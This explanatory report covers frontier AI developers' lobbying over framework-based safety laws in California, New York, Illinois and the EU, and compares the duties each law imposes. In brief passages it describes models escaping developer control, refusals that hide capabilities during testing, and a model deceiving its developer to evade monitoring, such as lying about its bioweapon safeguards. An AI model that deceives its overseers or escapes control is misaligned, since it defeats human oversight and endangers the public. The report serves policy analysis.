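# How frontier AI developers have lobbied for safety laws built on their own published frameworks

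## What is a framework-based AI safety law, and what are the alternatives?

A framework-based AI safety law requires a company that trains the most capable AI models to write down how it will keep them from causing a catastrophe, publish that document, and follow it. The company decides most of the content. California enacted the first such law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. The companies covered, which the laws call frontier developers, lobbied over these laws. Some had been writing such documents for two years before any American legislature required them.

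California's act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Other laws deal with harms such as biased hiring software and lost jobs.

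### What a safety framework contains

Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, is about to release a new model. Its safety framework commits it to adding safeguards if the model crosses a capability threshold, in this case the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen. Larkspur tests this by having some biology graduates plan the laboratory work with the model's help and others plan it with only the internet, and outside experts compare the results. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Under the framework, a safety committee reviews the results, the chief executive signs off, and the release waits if the safeguards aren't ready.

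Real frameworks follow roughly this plan. METR, a research organization, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. It quotes Anthropic's version of the threshold above as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy such weapons. OpenAI has two levels, requiring safeguards before release for models that reach "High" and even during development for those that reach "Critical".

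A framework's value depends on its details, which vary between developers. All twelve frameworks that METR compared cover accountability and updating the document, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven address the need for testers to draw out everything a model can do. Without this, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in a test, even though a determined user may find a way around the refusals. Cohere's framework deals more with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs than with mass death, and xAI's outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize."

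Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these three were the companies with detailed policies before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, an intergovernmental meeting hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to publish their own frameworks by the next one, in France in early 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would name the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it chose them. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

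But the promise was voluntary, and nobody could fine a company for breaking it. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published no framework in late 2025, and IBM had only summarized its existing practices. California's legislature gave this unevenness as a reason to act. It found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

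### Four levels of legal duty

A legislature that wants to turn the practice into law can require a company to publish a framework, to follow it and describe it truthfully, to meet a standard set by someone else, or to get approval before releasing a model. These options differ most clearly when a company's framework is weak but honest. Suppose Larkspur raises its threshold so that only a model that could produce a weapon entirely unaided would cross it. Two employees do the testing in an afternoon, and the chief executive can overrule the safety committee. Larkspur publishes all of this and follows it exactly.

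Under a **duty to publish**, Larkspur complies as soon as it posts the document. Customers, journalists and Larkspur's own staff can then read how little the company does, and they may punish it for that in some way, but the state can't.

Besides publication, California's act imposes **a duty to keep to the framework and describe it truthfully**. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. Larkspur still complies, but it would break the law if it skipped the afternoon of testing or told the public that the testing was rigorous. A rival whose demanding framework requires twenty tests breaks the law if it misses one, even though it did far more than Larkspur. This gives companies some reason to promise little, and it is hard to predict how much concern for their reputation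 would offset that.

The act requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and the dangers of using a model inside the company. But Larkspur can choose where to set its threshold and can move it later, as long as it publishes the new version of its framework with a justification within 30 days. Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023, four of them from February to May 2026.

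An outside auditor doesn't necessarily change the answer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, so an honest auditor would probably have to report that Larkspur complies. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and might criticize the chief executive's power to overrule the committee.

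Under a **duty to meet an outside standard**, Larkspur's sincerity would not be a defense. The mid-2024 version of SB 1047, the California bill that preceded the present law, took this approach. According to a letter from Anthropic (2024) to the chair of an Assembly committee, the bill required developers to test a model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, and to consider guidance that state agencies had yet to write. Larkspur would struggle to show that two employees' work over an afternoon gave that assurance.

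*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places outside standards on a spectrum from principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Larkspur would clearly violate such a rule, because it didn't run the protocol. Under a principle, a regulator would have to argue that Larkspur's threshold is unreasonable, and would need staff with enough expertise to win that argument. According to the paper, rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better but cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain of what the law requires.

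Outside standards aren't always demanding either. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define "appropriate" tiers of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Larkspur's extremely high threshold certainly meets that last condition, so any objection to it would have to rest mainly on the word "appropriate".

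**A duty to obtain approval before release.** Under a licensing law, Larkspur has to persuade a regulator that the model is safe enough to release, and with that test report it would likely fail. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed requiring a license to deploy frontier models, and potentially to develop them. They also discussed a lighter option, a supervisor with the power to find and punish violations. The group included people working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. The group thought self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, but that a badly designed regime could stifle innovation. A licensing authority that can't judge a model well will either delay safe releases or approve dangerous ones.

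None of the American laws goes this far. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has a similar provision. This is a registration requirement rather than a license, since the statement has to identify the company, its offices, its owners and some people to contact. Larkspur would fill in the form, pay its share of the costs and keep operating its model.

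### Enforcement before and after harm

AI safety laws differ in how much they demand and in when the state can act. Pre-harm enforcement allows penalties or court orders for inadequate safety measures before any damage occurs, much as an inspector can fine a restaurant for a broken refrigerator before anybody falls ill. The alternative is to wait until harm occurs and then make the developer pay for it.

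Anthropic built its 2024 letter around this distinction. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties over a substandard plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic wanted what it called deterrence instead, arguing that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best. Under its proposal, the state could still act before any harm if a company failed to publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about one, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it could not punish a company because its plan was poor. The three state laws enacted later drew a similar line. They penalize developers for breaking their frameworks or lying about them, even before any harm, but not for setting a framework's threshold too high.

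A liability rule fills part of that gap after harm has occurred. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court would weigh the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had set it in motion. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer isn't responsible for an attack someone plans on its product, because it can't realistically prevent that. An AI developer, however, can train its model not to help, so it has a duty to look into such uses and take reasonable measures against them.

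Larkspur's framework satisfied every duty to publish and to comply, but after a disaster the victims' lawyers could compare it with its competitors' frameworks. Liability therefore indirectly imposes an outside standard, which rises as the rest of the industry improves. If Larkspur's managers think ahead, they will raise their standards now.

Liability depends on companies thinking ahead. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that companies skeptical of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril," but other people would bear most of the harm. A company also can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and damages for a disaster on this scale could exceed that. Beyond that limit, a worse disaster costs the company nothing more. A plaintiff also has to show that the defect in the company's plan contributed to the harm, which may be difficult when the attacker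 had other sources of help.

The enacted state laws create no special liability rule of this kind. They leave existing rights to damages in place, and New York and Illinois specify that their acts give private citizens no new right to sue over a violation. An injured person would have to rely on ordinary law, where a published framework could presumably be used as evidence of what a company knew and promised.

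### The five texts and the people around them

Most of the lobbying concerned five texts. The American ones all set their scope partly by the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Vetoed | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train |
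| Code of Practice (EU) | Published July 10, 2025 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Safety chapter: providers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
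| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |

The main developers here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They compete with one another, and a rule that codifies what one of them already does may be a real burden on another. Investors have separate interests. A venture capital firm may own stakes in many small AI companies, and can dislike a rule that a large developer can easily follow. Trade associations lobby for many companies, so an association can oppose a bill that one of its members supports.

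State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the legislation in New York.

Governors have mattered at least as much, because they can veto a bill or bargain over its text. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 and then convened an expert working group. SB 53 was meant to implement that group's recommendations, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor." In New York, Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers, who passed the rewrite the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, which Morrison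 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first to mandate independent safety audits.

In Europe the counterpart is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Independent experts prepared the Code of Practice, and the Commission confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's obligations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and prove compliance some other way. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

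## What did developers ask California to change in SB 1047, and what did they get?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). Anthropic offered to support the bill if it no longer let the state judge the contents of companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for federal rules, while Google and Meta warned that it would damage AI development in California.

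### The bill in early summer 2024

Even the first versions of SB 1047 relied on safety frameworks, which the bill called safety and security protocols, but they gave the state a good deal of control over those protocols. Under the March text, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. If it concluded that it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it needed a protocol and had to implement all applicable guidance from a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

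In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this early exemption, partly because a company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and tightened the bill in other ways. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs now needed a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as something less than certainty. The protocol had to describe tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers also had to send the protocol to the Division, consider the Division's guidance, and report safety incidents, such as a dangerous theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

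Larkspur, the fictional company with the weak but honest framework, would have risked penalties under this text even if nobody had been hurt. If it had spent $200 million on a model, not counting labor, the attorney general could have sought up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

From 2028, Larkspur would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before it could release a model. A compulsory certificate from a state-accredited auditor works much like a license, although no official would have approved the model. The committee insisted that the bill created no licensing regime. Later drafts required an annual audit instead.

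The committee also called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The developers objected mostly to the state oversight, penalties and liability that the bill attached to those procedures.

### Anthropic's letter of July 23

In its letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic accepted the bill's purpose. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that following its own framework had been a reasonable burden through two product launches. It wanted companies to decide what their protocols contained, the state to enforce mainly honesty before any harm occurred, and the quality of a company's protocol to help determine its liability after a catastrophe.

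Anthropic called the liability rule the core of its proposal. The June text already had a similar provision, which required the Division to draft model jury instructions that weighed how rigorous a company's protocol was and how it compared with those of similar developers. Anthropic wanted to make this comparison the main check on a protocol's quality by removing most of the checks that applied before a disaster.

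Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the industry's first framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that if the company that wrote the framework had this much trouble, a new state office that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things. This is a good argument against detailed testing rules, but a weaker one against "reasonable assurance", which set a goal and let the company choose its methods. Anthropic's remaining worry about that standard was that officials would have to decide, before any harm, whether the company's methods were good enough.

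The letter also contained a long list of narrower requests:

- **No new agency.** Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, whose broad mandate it thought might let officials pursue a political agenda at the expense of startups. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, would get the power to raise the threshold for covered models, but not to lower it.
- **Fifteen days for incident reports.** A 72-hour deadline, Anthropic argued, would distract the people trying to deal with the incident.
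- **Narrower whistleblower protection.** The bill would protect a developer's direct employees when they reported false statements or violations of the protocol. Anthropic feared that broader wording would encourage leaks of trade secrets, and that the reference to contractors could reach even food vendors.
- **No rules for cloud companies or prices.** Anthropic asked the legislature to drop identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power, which it said duplicated federal requirements, along with a rule requiring uniform prices.
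- **Less exact test plans.** A training run can last months, so Anthropic thought it impractical to specify every test, in reproducible detail, before starting one.
- **Softer remedies.** The bill would lose its references to perjury. A court could no longer order a company to delete a model's weights, but could make it lock a minimal number of copies away under strict security.
- **A clearer line for modified models.** Somebody who fine-tuned another company's model, that is, trained it further on new data, would become its legal developer after spending $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater.
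- **An exclusion for national security.** Harm from military and intelligence operations in line with US objectives would not count, and neither would a catch-all category of other grave harms.

The whistleblower request mattered more than its place on the list suggests. Suppose an engineer at Larkspur believes the published threshold is absurdly high, but the company follows its protocol and describes it accurately. The engineer would have no violation or false statement to report, so Anthropic's version of the bill would offer no protection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The Markup that employees were in the best position to guard against the dangers and that companies shouldn't be trusted to follow their own procedures. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the whistleblower provisions, even in long letters to lawmakers.

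Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the changes it requested. It already had a framework, so a duty to publish one would add little work for Anthropic and would force slower rivals to catch up. It had also taken $6 billion in investment from Google and Amazon, according to The Nation (2024), and both companies sell the cloud computing that the identity checks and pricing rule would have covered. This doesn't show that Anthropic's arguments were insincere, but a company acting only in its own interest would have made many of the same requests.

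The Nation reported that Wiener's team liked most of the proposals, though he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. Safety groups were disappointed because they had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight.

### What the legislature changed in August

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on August 15. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* attributed the changes to Anthropic's suggestions. Several of the changes, especially the removal of the perjury provision, also addressed complaints from other opponents. The table compares the June text with Anthropic's requests and with the bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

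| Subject | June text | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the protocol | Must give "reasonable assurance" | The company decides | Must meet a duty of "reasonable care" |
| Publication | Copy to the Division | Public version, redacted where appropriate | Redacted public version |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No new agency | No Division; a nine-member board approves rules and guidance from the existing agency |
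| Fines before harm | For violations generally | For not publishing or following a protocol, false statements, or imminent risk | Large fines only for imminent risk |
| Liability after harm | Protocol quality in model jury instructions | Protocol quality helps decide "reasonable care" | Protocol quality relevant but not conclusive |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report noncompliance | Direct employees only, on narrower subjects | Employees and contractors, also on dangers that break no law |
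| Audits | From 2028 | No specific request | From 2026 |
| Cloud customer checks | Required | Remove | Required |
| Uniform prices | Required | Remove | Removed |

THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) explained that the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance", an unfamiliar phrase, with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. Courts have long judged whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would. But the bill still constrained what a developer's protocol contained, because its protections had to satisfy the developer's duty of care. The bill also still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

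Larkspur's framework would still have been unacceptable under the final text. The attorney general could have asked a court to order Larkspur to do better, but couldn't have sought the large penalties over two employees' afternoon of testing unless harm followed or was imminent. The final text was in one respect more lenient on fines than Anthropic's proposal. If a company published no protocol but hurt nobody, it would have faced a court order, whereas Anthropic had been willing to let the state seek penalties.

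In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original. It judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain. The benefits it listed were honest public frameworks, a clearer standard of care, and pressure on companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden.

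Anthropic's assessment was not an endorsement, and it still had complaints. The agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole act, including its language about reasonable care. The state might therefore use audits to impose standards that it couldn't impose directly. Anthropic's best understanding was that this wouldn't cause unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, but it found the text ambiguous. It also objected to the attorney general's broad power to seek court orders before any harm, and repeated its July complaints about incident deadlines, whistleblowers and cloud customers. It considered all of this manageable if the state used its powers sparingly. In the same letter, Anthropic argued more generally for regulation that can adapt as the field changes.

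### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day, but no amendment to the bill could have met its objection. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate them, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise on them. It argued that if states competed for the few specialists available, oversight would be weaker everywhere. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California.

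Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill. That was nearly right, but OpenAI did object to giving the attorney general and the new board responsibility for overseeing protocols against weapons risks. It did not object to what a protocol had to contain, how soon a company had to report an incident or how large the fines were.

The point about federal expertise is reasonable but limited, and the final text partly addressed it by requiring state guidance to be at least consistent with that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and the US AI Safety Institute. It was less clear whether Congress would act. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. By its own description, one backed the AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources and one funded education about AI. None of those aims involves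 a safety duty for OpenAI. Anthropic agreed that these rules might in theory belong at the federal level, but expected Congress to act too late.

Google predicted in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, according to The Markup.

Meta had written to Wiener in June. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complaining of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Anthropic made a very similar point a month later and concluded that each company should set its own standard for now. Meta also objected to the bill's approach to liability. Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* reported Meta's complaint about "disproportionate obligations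 on model developers", who might have to answer for what other people did with their technology.

Meta had more reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to worry about responsibility for modified models, because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until somebody fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that defined a covered model. Much smaller modifications can matter. The Assembly committee noted OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). By comparison, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety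 across such a wide range of modifications. The later standard of reasonable care reduced the problem because it didn't require a guarantee, but it left unclear what a careful developer should do about modifications it can't see.

Wiener replied to Meta that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source models. He also told the San Francisco Chronicle, in the article that Government Technology republished, that he was only asking large developers to do the testing they had publicly promised.

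Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should pass the bill, according to the news explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. Anthropic asked for a law under which companies publish frameworks of their own design, but the industry did not collectively support one in 2024. OpenAI and Google also had frameworks, but neither backed even the amended bill, which would have made frameworks compulsory.

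### Trade associations and investors

The opponents registered with the Assembly committee in June were trade associations and other business groups, and none was a frontier developer. Many of their objections went further than the developers'. After the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* to legislators conceded that the changes had dealt with some problems, such as perjury, but said no amount of clarification could fix the bill. It said many Chamber members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and it preferred a national approach.

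The Chamber compared a frontier model to an engine and argued that it would be unfair to hold the engine's designer automatically liable for a dangerous car that somebody else built around it. But under the final text, liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the text excluded harms that the developer's own model had not caused or materially enabled. The comparison works better for another of the Chamber's examples, a downloadable model that a stranger retrains on weapons data. Anthropic had compared models with laptops and reached the opposite conclusion, because a developer can train a model to refuse.

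Other associations doubted that the danger was real or that the state should act yet. NetChoice (2024) called the harms theoretical because nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing such a model. That was true, but the bill was about models more powerful than those of the time, so the lack of mass casualties so far was weak evidence about the risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature, said it duplicated federal work, and warned that small businesses would lose access to open-source models.

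Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which addressed an earlier version of the bill, argued that it favored the largest companies and might violate the First Amendment by restraining the publication of code. It also warned that developers could go to prison for perjury. Startup founders turned this warning into a claim that software developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse. They were wrong, because the perjury penalty applied only to people who lied to the state about a model's safety or testing. The August amendments removed that penalty.

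The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had its own interests as an investor in startups, argued in an August 2 letter to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles in a competitive industry (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners, compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified.

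### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the legislative history on FastDemocracy, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29 over concerns about which models it covered, as Foley & Lardner (2024) reported. In his veto message, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

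Newsom's reason for vetoing the bill was closer to the California Chamber's case than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The Chamber had complained that the bill equated size with risk and would therefore miss cheaper models that could do the same harm. This was accurate, because the state agency could adjust the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum. The obvious remedy was to cover more companies, but the Chamber was already complaining that the bill covered too many. Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to the federal government, writing that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold.

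## How did SB 53 become a law about disclosure, and which companies supported it?

SB 53 began in 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). Scott Wiener expanded it into a broader AI safety bill in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating developers. The new version required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its liability provisions, which would have put pressure on developers over what their frameworks contained. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 before it became law.

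### The governor's working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California design workable safeguards: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach and took no position on any bill.

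The group trusted developers to assess their own models, because nobody else knows those models as well, and wanted them to publish the results. It also wanted others to be able to check those results through whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it, as a warning.

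The science of testing AI models was immature, so the group also favored policies that would produce evidence to inform later ones. That is a decent reason to start with disclosure, though a weaker reason to require nothing more, because the evidence only helps if somebody eventually acts on it.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that most of the report's recommendations resembled the bill Newsom had just vetoed, except that the report barely discussed liability. Wiener followed the report on this point too. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

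### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics: thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment, internal use, industry and international standards, the review of test results before a release, updates to the framework, the response to safety incidents, and the internal governance that puts these processes into practice. The company must review the framework at least once a year. The word "approaches" is broad enough that the fictional Larkspur could probably cover outside assessment by writing that it doesn't use any.

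When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document many already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

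Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies involved.

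Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer may use a powerful model internally well before releasing it, and a transparency report isn't due until the release. These summaries, which the public can't see, are therefore the state's main chance to learn about the risk before then.

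The ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The civil penalty of up to $1 million depends on the severity of the violation and applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

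SB 53's whistleblower protections go further than the ones Anthropic proposed in 2024. Suppose again that Larkspur follows its framework exactly, but an engineer there thinks the company's threshold is absurdly high. Under SB 53 the engineer can go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if Larkspur hasn't broken any rule. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anybody else at Larkspur would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

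### What the Assembly took out

The Assembly Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill on August 29, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay criticizing OpenAI's position. The revised text followed on September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main differences between the summer version and the law, including one that made the law broader.

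| Subject | Summer 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that triggers the framework duty | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Changes to the law's scope | Attorney general can make them by regulation | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
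| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The audits were the largest loss. The Privacy Committee had added them only in July, following the working group's advice on third-party assessment, and had delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. An auditor checking whether Larkspur followed its own protocol might have found that it had skipped testing it claimed to do. Without audits, the attorney general will mostly depend on an employee speaking up or an incident exposing the problem.

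Under the higher revenue threshold, a company that earns $300 million a year and trains a model using more than 10^26 operations doesn't need a framework, though it would have needed one under the summer version of the bill. Such a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company that can afford one could probably also afford to write a framework.

The exclusion of smaller models is harder to reconcile with Newsom's warning, in his veto message, about small, specialized models. If Google or OpenAI trained a biology model with a tenth of the threshold computing power, it would not have to publish a framework or a transparency report for that model. A safety employee could still report a catastrophic risk from the model, because the whistleblower section covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models.

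An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general correct some of these gaps from 2027 by redefining "large developer", though only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead sends the Legislature recommendations every year, and lawmakers must pass another bill to change which companies are covered. Companies can still rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like.

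The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just earns $500 million a year and a negligible share for the largest developers. A company might commit several violations, and a court finding that it lied about safety could hurt its reputation far more than the fine. Still, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered the penalties relatively weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

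The final law narrowed the duty to report some incidents. Suppose a thief copies the weights of Larkspur's newest model. The summer version required Larkspur to tell the state within 15 days. Under the final law, Larkspur doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to someone's death or injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months. The 24-hour rule doesn't seem to help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A model that escaped control and destroyed $10 million worth of data would also have been reportable in July, but no longer is unless the event falls into another category.

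One category still requires no actual harm. A developer must report a model that used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first and gave the example of a model that lies in routine testing about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work. This is probably the most useful category for early warning, although the developer has to judge whether the risk increased enough to count.

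The summer version would have made companies describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and what limits they had placed on outside testers. A company releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would also have had to explain why. The final law drops these provisions and requires summaries instead.

Some changes strengthened the bill. The final text lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. It also explicitly requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, while the July text only required them to write, implement and publish their protocols.

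### OpenAI's request for deemed compliance

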